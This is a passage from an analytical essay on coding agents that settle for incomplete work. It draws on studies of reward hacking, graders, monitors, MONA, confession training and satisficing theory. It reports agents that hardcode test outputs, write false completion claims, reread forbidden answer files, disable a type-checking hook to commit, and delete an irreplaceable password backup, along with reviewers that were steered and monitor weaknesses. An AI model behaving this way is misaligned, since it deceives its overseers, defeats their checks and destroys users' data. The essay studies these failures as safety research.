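| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell, but far more of the passes appear to be real. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the monitor was also used to measure it, so any shortcut it missed would count as a real pass. The monitor also wouldn't react to an agent that simply stops at 12, a limitation of such monitors that Fu warned about.

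Graders can also reward good steps. In *FLARE* (2026), a model graded individual steps of each run, and training with these grades gave better results on all four coding benchmarks than training on the final pass or fail alone. The danger is that an agent learns to perform the steps without achieving their purpose. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lean4AgenticRL* that if a grader rewards repeated attempts to fix and retest, an agent can run the same test command several times without changing anything.

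They guard against this in two ways. A program penalises repeated and empty commands but never awards points for avoiding them. They also keep the reward for each stage small compared with the reward for the result. A passing run earns 1 and a failing run −1, and a stage's grade changes that score by at most 0.5 in a passing run and 0.2 in a failing one. A failing run with the best possible stage grades still scores −0.8, below a passing run with poor ones.

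A grader that reads the transcript can still be unreliable. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task, the transcript and the result for 40 runs and asked whether the agent had hacked its reward. The model's accuracy was 36.4%, worse than random guessing. It missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. Transcript graders will probably do better on narrow factual questions, such as whether the agent ever opened a file, which Smyth and colleagues could check with a program.

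The Qwen Team found that models trained to build web pages learned to write longer and longer code when the grader looked at code and screenshots. Training with a grader that clicked through the page in a browser didn't cause this, and it produced better pages. The equivalent check in the shop would be to open all 40 pages as a customer who pays in another currency.

### How MONA changes the training signal

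Sometimes an agent helps write the check later used to judge its work. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied this in *MONA* with a Gemini 1.5 Flash model. The model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem, and another model scored them for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The Gemini model then wrote a program and was rewarded for the share of those tests the program passed.

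When an agent writes tests and then a program, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with the rewards from both steps. Suppose a thorough set of tests and an easy set are equally correct, so each earns 0.9, and the second reward is the share of tests the program passes. If the program passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the easy ones, the total is 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for easy ones, so training favours easy tests.

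MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each step only on its own reward. Both sets of tests now earn 0.9, and the test-writing step gets no credit for making the next step easier. To keep the agent working towards a distant goal, an overseer can add approval for steps that look likely to help later. The overseer has to judge this before seeing the results.

Farquhar and colleagues trained ten models with ordinary training and ten with MONA, using the same scores for both. The ordinarily trained models earned more reward than the MONA models but wrote worse programs, as measured by held-out tests, because they had learned to write simple tests and code that only had to pass those tests. The researchers had prompted the model to start as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it but made the set-up less realistic.

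The requirement to judge in advance mattered in another experiment, in which an agent had to remove the applicant's nationality from a loan application before deciding on the loan. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary. MONA prevented this when approval came from a model that judged the summary, but the hints came back when approval depended on what a frozen copy of the agent would later decide.

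MONA doesn't prevent shortcuts that take only one step. The agent could still hardcode the expected outputs when it wrote the program. Ending a run at 12 conversions and writing a false closing message are arguably single steps too. MONA would help there only if the overseer noticed that 28 places remained, and an ordinary grader could have noticed that too. Farquhar and colleagues also expect MONA to reduce performance somewhat, since the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize as good. They don't recommend it for current systems.

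### Rewarding a separate confession

Another approach is to keep the main reward, despite its flaws, and separately reward the model for reporting honestly on its work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After giving its answer, the model receives a request for a confession, in which it lists every instruction it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

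A model that cheats can therefore keep its reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect the model to admit it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns more on average. A confession that denies the cheating might also fool its judge half the time, but an honest one can point to the exact line where the model cheated. If the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, an honest confession earns more than a false one.

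In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI appears to count this as a share of all answers, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher.

OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. One task asked for sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge accepted these false counts. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, until the model confessed to nearly all its failures. The judge could confirm a mistake once the model had pointed it out.

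In the shop example, confession training should produce a second report that lists the 28 missing conversions. But the code still earns a reward of 1 for passing 12 tests, so the agent has no added reason to convert the rest. OpenAI says that confessions don't prevent bad behaviour. Lowering the main reward after a confession would give the agent a reason to finish, but also a reason to hide what it had left out.

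After training, a developer could give the confession to a new agent as a list of work to do, but this would help only with gaps the first agent knew about. OpenAI found that when a model failed to confess, it was nearly always genuinely confused, because the instructions were ambiguous or it hadn't noticed its mistake. An agent that never found the other 28 places would not list them in its confession.

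### Checklists, completion statements and reviewers

People who use agents usually can't retrain them, so they add instructions and checks. Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research describes a series of these; he added each one because the agents kept finding ways around the one before.

Greenblatt first told the agent to be thorough and to overcome its bias towards stopping early, but it often ignored these instructions. A checklist to complete before exiting worked somewhat better, although the agent would fix a few of the problems it found and skip the remaining steps. He had to make it return to the top of the list after each round of fixes, and it still put problems off as future work.

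To enforce the checklist, he changed the harness so that the agent could exit only after producing a set statement, roughly that it had thoroughly completed the task and the entire checklist. The agent didn't follow the checklist properly without this requirement. Even with the requirement, it sometimes produced the statement when it was false, and the harness couldn't check whether it was true.

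Splitting the work also helped. A planning agent divided the job into smaller tasks, reviewed each result and created another task for anything missing. The improvement fits the view that agents lose track of long jobs, but smaller tasks also make omissions easier to see and give agents less reason to save effort.

Reviewers with a fresh context found many of the gaps, and telling them what kind of cheating to look for made them better at it. They had several weaknesses:

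- When the working agent started its own reviewer, it sometimes gave instructions that led to a gentler review.
- Reviewers believed misleading write-ups, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them to look for the exact form of cheating involved.
- Runs that cheated and exaggerated could get better reviews than runs that had achieved more.
- Reviewers seemed to judge a project less well if it had already used regular reviews to guide its work, perhaps because the agents had in effect been working to satisfy a reviewer.

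Greenblatt estimates that measures he tailored to his own problems resolved about 80% of one aspect and 50% of another, but they also made the work slower and more bloated. He wasted time having an agent tune a mix of solutions before he learned that one of them cheated. These are one user's estimates, based mostly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The pattern is still plausible, because each check was applied to something the agent wrote about its work.

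Fu is more positive about simple remedies. A "crude forced loop", which presumably sends the agent back to work when it declares the task done, can help a lot, as can better examples for the model to imitate before reinforcement learning. Fu also recommends work on training data, reward design and monitoring. A forced loop should help most when the agent could have continued but didn't. It will help less when the agent can't find its mistake, as BOBA-Bench showed with vague failure messages. SATISFIX and the tool for handing a task to a person also changed agents' behavior without retraining, each for a narrower problem.

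Fu reports that the problem tends to get worse as models become larger and more capable, whereas Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models. Both could be right, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes when combining features, which narrows the gap in SpecBench, but it may also be better at guessing how little a grader will check.

### Work that nobody can check cheaply

All these remedies require someone who can recognise finished work, or at least notice that a piece is missing. Even experts may struggle to do this for a research plan or a long, loosely specified software project.

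The Qwen Team thinks developers can keep up with improving models if they keep rebuilding their graders. It argues that no fixed reward will stay effective, because a stronger model finds flaws in the reward that a weaker one missed. For long software projects, the team uses an agent that inspects the finished code and compares it with the specification over several rounds. Training examples chosen by this agent gave better results than the same number chosen at random. The team also trained models on the reactions of software engineers at the company, which raised the score on one internal benchmark by 13.3 percentage points. But users can object only to what they notice, and silence is hard to interpret. In the team's data, 76.6% of user replies expressed no clear verdict.

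Greenblatt doubts that commercial pressure will solve the problem where results are hard to measure. Companies might collect better labels for the tasks they care about most, or concentrate on work with simple metrics, but neither would help much with conceptual research. He thinks the most likely outcome is a period in which even very capable AIs produce sloppy work that looks good. He is also unsure how much of this behaviour would disappear if developers perfected the rewards for their current training tasks.

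Barak and colleagues are more hopeful about confessions, because the judge can grade them without having the right answer. Developers could therefore train confessions on every kind of task, including those they can't grade well. But a model can only confess to mistakes it can detect. An agent might report that it skipped three of the ten experiments in a research plan, because its transcript shows this. It is much less likely to report that the other seven tested the idea poorly if it, like the judge, can't tell that they did.

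## Whether these agents are satisficers in the strict sense

Reinforcement learning has its own definitions of satisficing, which are exact enough to compare with what coding agents do. Most of them concern the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options. Each option gives a random reward with a fixed average that the agent doesn't know. The agent can learn the averages only by trying the options, and it loses reward each time it tries a poor one.

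### Regret measured from a threshold

Researchers usually score a bandit agent by its regret: the average reward of the best option minus that of the chosen option, added up over all plays. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, measured the loss from a threshold M instead. An option with average reward m falls short by

max(M − m, 0),

so any option at or above M costs nothing. Suppose three options average 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. A hundred plays of each would cost:

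| Option's average | Ordinary regret | Satisficing regret, M = 0.5 | Satisficing regret, M = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50 | 10 | 35 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the threshold at 0.5, an agent that plays the middle option a hundred times accumulates 30 units of ordinary regret and no satisficing regret. With the threshold at 0.75, only the best option meets it, so a satisficer has to find the same option as a maximiser.

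The definition has a second part, because the agent never knows the averages for certain. Reverdy and colleagues let it settle on an option once it is sufficiently sure that the option meets the threshold. The regret of a play is zero if the agent's confidence exceeds the required level, 1 − δ, and otherwise equals the shortfall. An agent that demands certainty (δ = 0) never stops exploring, while one that accepts 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) settles after a finite number of plays.

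Oddly, this allowance means that if a lucky streak makes an agent 96% sure that the 0.4 option exceeds 0.5, further plays of that option add no regret. In *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018) objected that Reverdy and colleagues had obtained finite regret partly by changing what regret means.

*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) later dropped the allowance and counted every shortfall, however confident the agent was. Its method runs an ordinary learning algorithm for a while, picks one of the options the algorithm played, and tries that option a set number of times. It then stays with the option as long as a cautious estimate of its average reward remains above the threshold, and starts again if the estimate does not. If a good enough option exists, the expected total shortfall stays below a fixed amount however long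 the agent plays.

Reverdy and colleagues had concluded that an agent that demands certainty must keep accumulating regret. They took that bound from an older problem in which the learner has no threshold to compare its options with. This probably explains the disagreement, since knowing the threshold gives the learner useful information.

A software task usually has several requirements, and a large surplus on one doesn't make up for failing another. *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (2019) handles this by giving each objective its own threshold and satisficing regret. Full completion is this kind of satisficing, with a threshold for every stated requirement. In the dashboard task, the fast version with altered charts met the speed requirement but fell far short on appearance.

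### A rule that settles on good enough

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi studied a simple rule called risk-sensitive satisficing. The agent gives each option the value

n × (E − R),

where n is how often it has tried the option, E is the average reward it has seen from it, and R is the aspiration level. It then plays the option with the highest value.

Suppose R is 0.5, and the agent has averaged 0.6 over 20 tries of the middle option and 0.9 over four tries of the best one. The values are 2.0 and 1.6, so it stays with the middle option. If both had averaged 0.4, the values would be −2.0 and −0.4, and the agent would pick the option it had tried less. It therefore tends to favor familiar options when something averages above R, and less familiar ones when nothing does.

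Each play changes an option's value, on average, by the option's true average minus R. The middle option gains 0.1 per play and the 0.4 option loses 0.1, so a lucky start can't keep a poor option valued above a better one forever. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi proved that the agent eventually plays only options above R, if there are any. They also argued that its ordinary regret stays finite if R is halfway between the two best options, which here is 0.75. That proof uses some approximations, which their simulations supported. An agent would rarely know enough to set R there, and they describe having such a level as a type of "cheating".

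In November 2026, Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, showed that the same rule amounts to estimating each option as

(1 − share) × R + share × E,

where share is the fraction of all plays that went to that option. This resembles Bayesian estimation, in which an initial guess gives way to evidence, with the aspiration level as the initial guess. If the 0.4 option has had 20% of the plays, its estimate is 0.48. If the agent then neglects it until its share falls to 2%, the estimate drifts up to 0.498, although the agent has discarded no data. Shinriki and colleagues call this "pseudo-forgetting".

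When no option can reach the aspiration level, the agent in this model keeps searching until something lowers that level. In simulations with eight options and a level of 1.0, its regret grew in proportion to the number of plays. A version that lowered the level as evidence came in had less regret.

### Settling because time is short

Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, gave a different reason to settle. Suppose a vast number of options have average rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one try reveals an option's average reward exactly. Finding the best option could take as many tries as there are options, while finding one above 0.9 takes ten tries on average.

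Suppose also that the agent discounts later rewards by 1% per play, so that its whole future is worth about 100 plays. If it settles on the first option above 0.9, it loses roughly 0.5 on each of ten tries and then about 0.05 per play, or around 10 in total. Thompson sampling, a popular method that plays each option with the probability that it is the best, would keep trying new options because a better one almost certainly remains, and would lose about 50.

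The right level depends on the time available. By the same calculation, an agent with a future worth 10,000 plays does better to keep looking until it finds an option above 0.99.

Russo and Van Roy also use the term "satisficing regret", but they measure it from a threshold a fixed distance below the best option and let it go negative. With the threshold at 0.5, each play of the 0.9 option would count as −0.4. Their agent therefore still gains from exceeding the threshold, and settles only because searching uses up time. This is maximising that takes search time into account, which Simon distinguished from satisficing. Shinriki and colleagues also class Russo and Van Roy's problem as different from their own.

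### Maximising the chance of passing

None of these papers studies coding agents, so applying their definitions to such agents is analysis, not a reported result.

An agent trained on a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing earns nothing extra for work that is better than it needs to be to pass. From outside, it looks like a satisficer whose aspiration level is the pass mark. But the agent can rarely be sure that it will pass, and its expected reward equals its chance of passing. To maximise expected reward, it has to make that chance as large as possible, even when it is already high.

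The bandit papers draw the same line. Feng and colleagues point out that trying to clear a threshold as often as possible is an ordinary maximising problem, in which each option's reward is its chance of clearing the threshold. Reverdy and colleagues include that problem among their variants. In another variant, the agent accepts any option whose chance of clearing the threshold is at least a second level, Π. So the pass mark can be identical for two agents that behave differently:

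- A satisficer accepts any option with p ≥ Π.
- A pass-maximiser chooses the option with the largest p.

A pass-maximiser can even deliberately produce work that is worse on average. Suppose the pass mark is 60. One design would score 70 on average with a standard deviation of 5, and another would score 80 with a standard deviation of 20. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the first passes about 98% of the time and the second about 84%. An agent that maximises average quality picks the second, while a pass-maximiser picks the first and gives up ten points of average quality for a higher chance of passing. A satisficer with Π at 80% can take either.

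### What would tell them apart

In the shop's code, suppose the agent has these ways to finish, with invented chances of passing the 12 tests and any review of how it passed them:

| What the agent does | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Converts the 12 tested places and submits | 90% |
| Also reruns the tests on a clean copy | 96% |
| Also adds code that recognises the test inputs | 99% |

A satisficer with Π at 85% submits straight away. A pass-maximiser reruns the tests and then cheats, because cheating raises its certainty by another three points. All three versions leave 28 places unconverted, so we can't tell from the amount of missing work which kind of agent was responsible.

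The effort of extra steps can make a pass-maximiser look like a satisficer. If each extra step takes effort equivalent to losing 0.04 in reward, the pass-maximiser reruns the tests, which gains 0.06, but doesn't cheat, which gains only 0.03, so it stops at 96%. If the effort per step falls to the equivalent of 0.01, it also cheats, while the satisficer still submits at 90%. Reducing the effort per step could therefore help to tell the two apart, unless the satisficer's aspiration level also rises.

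Cheating distinguishes a satisficer from a pass-maximiser only in some cases. Suppose honest work passes with probability h, and cheating is caught with probability q and passes otherwise. A pass-maximiser cheats whenever 1 − q is greater than h. A satisficer that considers honest work first, and accepts any option whose chance of passing is at least Π, cheats only if h is below Π and 1 − q is at least Π. The two therefore disagree when h is at least Π but 1 − q is higher still. If honest work is nearly certain to fail and cheating meets the threshold, both cheat.

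This makes the existing experiments hard to interpret, because honest success is difficult or impossible in most of them. In *Why do models task game*, GPT-OSS-120B had used all its guesses in the number game, and its best honest guess, 690, had a probability of about 0.6%. It had already read the correct answer, 661, in the forbidden file. Either kind of agent would prefer 661. Its decision to read the file again in case the number had changed is more telling. That looks like an attempt to be more certain, though this is a single transcript and rereading the file took almost no effort.

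### Where the word fits

The prime-number task gives the clearest sign of a threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated far less when an honest function earned some credit, but the amount of credit made little difference. This result counts against the researchers' guess that it cheats in proportion to how unfair the scoring seems, and fits a satisficer whose aspiration level is "some credit" much better. A maximiser would also behave this way if it thought detection very likely, but the agent could read the scoring script and see that it only counted passing tests.

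In the dashboard runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro kept working after hearing that the project was over, when a pass-maximiser would have had nothing left to gain. A satisficer with an unmet target of 150 milliseconds would keep searching, much as the agent does in the model by Shinriki and colleagues. In the run with the unreliable timer, the agent submitted with an estimate of 149 milliseconds, whereas an agent seeking certainty would have wanted a wider margin.

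That second run is ambiguous because the agent expected to be able to try again. If each submission independently has a 60% chance of passing and the agent can make three, it passes at least once about 94% of the time. Submitting early could then be a low-effort way to raise the chance of passing. Making the first submission final would help distinguish satisficing from maximising, because an agent maximising its chance of passing should take more measurements first, while a satisficer that regards 60% as enough should still submit early.

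One run in *Separating cheating and aversion in task gaming* also looks like settling. Under proportional credit, Qwen3-Coder-30B stopped at one reported error with more than half its steps unused. It acknowledged in its closing message that errors remained but wrote that "the essential requirements have been met". However, the last error was probably hiding others, so fixing it might have lowered the score. An agent that understood this could have stopped to maximise its score.

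### Where it misleads

"Satisficing" is a poor description of an agent that quits without an acceptable result. Given 258 type errors, Qwen3-Coder-30B usually quit early without committing anything. A satisficer still aiming for a passing commit would have kept looking for one, and a pass-maximiser would have used a workaround, which had at least some chance of passing, but most runs didn't use one. The quitting runs count as satisficing only if the aspiration level collapsed almost at once, and in that case the term adds little to saying that the agent gave up.

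The term "satisficer" also misleads when an agent works hard to pass a check. Researchers blocked GPT-OSS-120B from skipping the type-checking hook and told it to fix the errors. More often than not, it tried another way to get around the hook. Sometimes it switched the hook off, committed, and switched it back on. A satisficer could also do this, since the block had removed an option it found acceptable. But describing such an agent as content with "good enough" would hide how much effort it put into passing the check without fixing the errors.

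GPT-OSS-120B doesn't behave exactly like a pass-maximiser either. When it had done the repairs honestly, it always chose the more thorough of two reviews. A strict pass-maximiser should prefer the lighter review even then, because a more thorough one can only add ways to fail. The comparison with honest repairs used a single run, so the result may not reflect how the model behaves in general.

Turner's objection also applies here. Training on a pass-or-fail reward may well produce an agent that stops when the work looks likely enough to pass. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's satisficing rule can do very well by a maximiser's standard.

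### How specification satisficing differs

Wang and Zhang took the word "satisficing" from Simon because the agent accepts its weaker choice as good enough, but their definition fits neither a satisficer nor a pass-maximiser.

In the cattrs case, a satisficer that takes the first acceptable option would have stopped at the agent's first design, which met the requirement. The agent instead dropped that design to keep an old error message, which was optional, and so gave up the requirement.

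The agent in the bandit papers is also given its threshold, so it cannot misunderstand what counts as enough. Suppose a task requires 0.7, but the agent has reasoned that 0.5 is enough. A hundred plays of the 0.6 option then produce a satisficing regret of 10 under the task's threshold and zero under the agent's. In specification satisficing, the failure is the difference between those two thresholds.

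Wang and Zhang list four kinds of reason. Only one, a lowered standard, closely resembles Simon's falling aspiration level, and it accounted for a small share of the cases agents reported.

A pass-maximiser, for its part, doesn't need to believe that it has met the requirement. It needs only a grader that will pass the work. Different changes to a task should therefore move the three kinds of agent:

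| Change to the task | Satisficer | Pass-maximiser | Agent with a weaker reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra checking becomes free | Submits as before | Checks more | Checks against its own reading |
| The grader starts to test a neglected requirement | Changes course if its chance of passing falls below Π | Changes course if another option is now likelier to pass | Continues, unless it learns how the grader reads the requirement |
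| The description rules out the weaker reading, but the grader stays the same | Submits as before | Submits as before | Meets the requirement |

The last change and the rewording suggested for the cattrs task would most cleanly separate the weaker reading from the other two, because both leave the reward unchanged. SATISFIX is a less clean test because a pass-maximiser would also change its behaviour if it expected closer scrutiny.

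## Whether agents that aim only for enough would be safer

Some safety researchers have wanted to build AI systems that stop once they have achieved enough, even though coding agents that settle for less cause trouble for their users. These researchers worry about maximisers, which pursue a goal for as long as they can get more of it. Developers can rarely write down everything they care about, and a maximiser will sacrifice whatever they left out if that raises its score. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a system that trades shares for profit with no regard for whether it crashes the market. A system that aimed only for a modest profit would seem to have less reason to cause a crash.

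### Armstrong's objection

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong imagined an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes and whose aspiration level is an expected utility of 9. It can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. A maximiser would keep making paperclips or, if its utility stopped rising at ten, might count them repeatedly to be certain.

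Armstrong objected that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can easily reach its target level of expected utility by becoming a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, so its expected utility is at least as high as that of a satisficer with the same goal. Rewriting itself may also be simpler for the satisficer than working out a complicated plan. Armstrong concluded that, without very well-made rules against satisficers becoming maximisers, people should assume the two are equally likely to be dangerous.

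A reader supplied an example in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself as a maximiser to reach its target. The satisficer wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips, and it enters a game show that starts with a fair coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it 9, which it can refuse in order to get 10. A satisficer would accept the 9, so its expected total before the toss is only 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for 10, which raises the expected total to 9. An agent that could commit to a whole strategy in advance wouldn't need to rewrite itself, but in this game it would still refuse the 9, as a maximiser would.

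The argument shows that a satisficer can accept an extreme plan, but not that it will choose one. Every plan above the level is acceptable, so the choice depends on how the agent searches and breaks ties, which the definition doesn't specify. A coding agent that takes the first acceptable option is more likely to stop at 12 conversions than to build a maximiser. The objection becomes more serious as agents get better at building other agents, because extreme plans become easier to find and carry out.

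Applying the threshold to the number of paperclips instead of to expected utility solves part of the problem. An agent that needs an expected total of 9 paperclips would accept a 10^-100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, because the expected total is 10. That gamble is almost worthless to an agent that gets no utility from paperclips beyond the ninth. But this second agent still maximises its capped utility, so it can always gain a little by raising its chance of having nine paperclips, say from 99% to 99.9%, perhaps by stopping people from interfering. A pass-maximiser has the same incentive to keep raising its chance of success.

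Requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the chosen level doesn't help either. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that such an agent could blind itself once it reached that level, since its expected utility can't fall if it gets no new information. A coding agent could similarly avoid running any test that might fail.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) limits how far an agent can depart from ordinary behaviour. It starts from a trusted base distribution of actions, such as the actions people might take, weighted by how likely they are to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions in that distribution.

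If D(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution, a quantilizer chooses a with probability Q(a) of at most D(a)/q. Suppose each action also has a hidden cost C(a), which is never negative. Then

E_Q[C] = Σ Q(a)C(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)C(a) = E_D[C]/q.

If q = 0.1 and the expected harm under the base distribution is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.1. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

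For example, suppose that one in 10,000 base actions is a disaster that does 100 units of harm and the rest do none, so a random base action does 0.01 units of harm on average. Suppose too that the disaster ranks highest because the utility function omits the harm. A maximiser chooses it every time and does 100 units of harm per decision. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses it once in 1,000 decisions on average, for an expected harm of 0.1 units per decision. With q = 0.01, the expected harm rises to 1 unit.

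Quantilizing partly answers Armstrong's objection. According to MIRI, maximising may be a good way to satisfice but not to quantilize. If people would hand a decision to a maximiser once in a million cases, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so at most once in 100,000.

Some current methods resemble quantilizing. A commenter on *Explained simply: quantilizers* suggests sampling N actions and keeping the best, which works almost as well as quantilizing. The best of ten samples can't do more harm than all ten together, so its expected harm is at most ten times that of a single sample. The commenter also notes that training on human feedback often includes a penalty for straying from a base model. That penalty doesn't automatically give the same protection. *When to use quantilization* explains that an agent maximising a mixture of reward and closeness to the base distribution tends to settle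 on one action, which could do unlimited hidden harm.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The guarantee depends on the base distribution, so quantilizing protects much better against shortcuts that are rare in that distribution than against common ones. Suppose 5% of programmers given the shop's task would stop at the 12 tested places, and a grader with a length penalty ranks their work highest. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then stop at 12 half the time.

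MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Long tasks raise a related problem if the agent quantilizes each step separately, and a coding agent may take hundreds of steps. Suppose harm requires three unusual steps in a row, each of which people take 1% of the time. People would cause it once in a million runs. An agent with q = 0.1 could take each step 10% of the time and cause it once in 1,000 runs. The agent could keep the original bound by quantilizing over whole runs, but somebody would have to supply a trusted distribution of them.

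The cost formula assumes that hidden effects are never good. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the guarantee holds only if any hidden benefits have an upper limit. Suppose half the base actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and half a hidden cost of 100. The average hidden effect is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might choose only from the costly half. When both hidden benefits and hidden costs can be arbitrarily large, an agent has a guarantee only if it imitates the base distribution.

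Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise this reward leaned forward and fell over. On the true measure of performance, the quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three tasks. The strictest quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, driving a car up a hill and playing pinball. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The trained systems could only approximate a true quantilizer from samples, which may explain why the results don't follow the theory.

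### Aiming for an acceptable range

A research group led by Jobst Heitzig has tried to do without maximising altogether. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, describe an agent that measures several things and tries to bring their expected totals into an acceptable region, called the aspiration set. In their example, the agent has to buy ten apples or oranges for at most €1 per item. If o and a are the numbers of oranges and apples and c is the cost, the aspiration set is

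o, a ≥ 0 and c ≤ o + a = 10.

Ten oranges for €8 and a mixture for €10 are both acceptable. The agent has no reason to buy an eleventh item or to look for the lowest price in town.

The agent needs a model of its environment and works roughly as follows:

1. It estimates which expected totals it can still reach after each possible action.
2. It picks one action freely, along with others that could balance its effect on the totals.
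3. It chooses randomly among these actions, with probabilities that keep the overall expected totals inside the aspiration set.
4. It sees what happened, then sets a new aspiration that it can still reach from there.

Suppose one shop sells only boxes of 14 apples and another only boxes of six. An agent that buys one box, choosing either shop with equal probability, gets ten apples on average but never exactly ten. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep the total from varying much.

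Since many actions usually fulfil the aspiration, the agent can choose among them based on safety. It might stay close to how people normally do the task, or avoid situations where a fault could make its surroundings very unpredictable. The researchers advise against maximising these measures of safety too, and would instead use them to weight a random choice among the actions.

The method can also put limits on probabilities. In the shop's code, the aspiration might be at least a 95% chance that all 40 places show the right currency, and at most a 1% chance that anything else changes. If some way of acting meets both conditions, the agent could finish the whole job without maximising anything.

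But the guarantee depends on a known, finite environment in which no situation ever recurs, and coding agents don't work in such an environment. *Aspiration-based designs* (2024), the project's introduction, also assumes, as a working hypothesis, that people must write the decision procedure by hand rather than let it emerge from training. This rules out agents whose decisions are made by one large neural network, including current coding agents. The project also leaves aside agents that get another system to do the maximising, so it doesn't fully answer Armstrong.

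### Doing more than the task asked

Today's agents can overreach even when their goal is modest. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 scenarios in which an ordinary request could lead the agent to do something the user hasn't authorised. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of some production passwords. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files. Three of the four products they tested deleted the backup.

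A satisficer that aims only for a tidy folder might well delete everything in it, since that is quick and leaves the folder tidy. The harm comes from how the agent reaches its goal, so a lower aspiration level would not prevent it.

Over about 7,500 runs, the rate of overeager behaviour depended heavily on the product used to run the model. In Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, it ranged from 5.4% to 27.7%, depending on the model. In OpenHands, which asks before continuing, it ranged from 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%, depending on the product.

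Explicit wording also made a large difference. Qu and colleagues ran paired scenarios in Claude Code, and agents overreached in none of the runs when the prompt stated what the user had consented to, but in 17.1% when that passage was removed. They consider it a flaw for a benchmark to state the limits, because an agent can then follow the wording without working out the limits for itself. A user who only wants to keep the passwords can still benefit from stating them.

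These rates don't show how often agents overreach in everyday use. Qu and colleagues designed each scenario to separate cautious from careless behaviour, and they studied agents with the permission check turned off.

Overreach and unfinished work may still share a cause. In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests that overeagerness is related to apparent-success-seeking or has a similar cause, though he had seen only a little overeagerness himself. Training an agent mainly to produce results that look right does little to make it respect limits that its grader doesn't check.

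### Giving an agent enough reward

A 2026 proposal applies satisficing to the reward. Some of the unintended preferences that an AI picks up in training may take few resources to satisfy. If an AI wants a high score from its grader, for example, developers can give it one. They would satisfy such preferences almost fully as long as they didn't catch the AI undermining their control, and add a small bonus for good work. The AI would then have little to gain from subverting them and a lot to lose.

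The same reasoning can apply to cheating on a task. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.9 for any run in which nobody catches it cheating, and another 0.1 if its work passes. If it can't pass honestly, cheating raises its expected reward only when the chance of getting caught is below 10%. The 0.9 it is sure to get by not cheating works like the partial credit in the prime-number experiment.

The proposal's author worries that AIs might also try less hard. Reward may be what keeps an agent going when its code has failed the tests for the tenth time. With less reward at stake, a tendency to save effort could win, and the agent would stop early. The shop example shows how easily this could happen. Suppose the grader checks all 40 places, the length penalty is 0.005 per thousand tokens, and the bonus is proportional to the number of conversions:

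| Work done | Reward only for conversions | 0.9 guaranteed, up to 0.1 for conversions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.90 |
| 12 places | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| All 40 places | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The guarantee makes doing nothing the best choice, even with a perfect grader. Developers could avoid this by removing the length penalty or offering a larger bonus, but a larger bonus also makes cheating more attractive.

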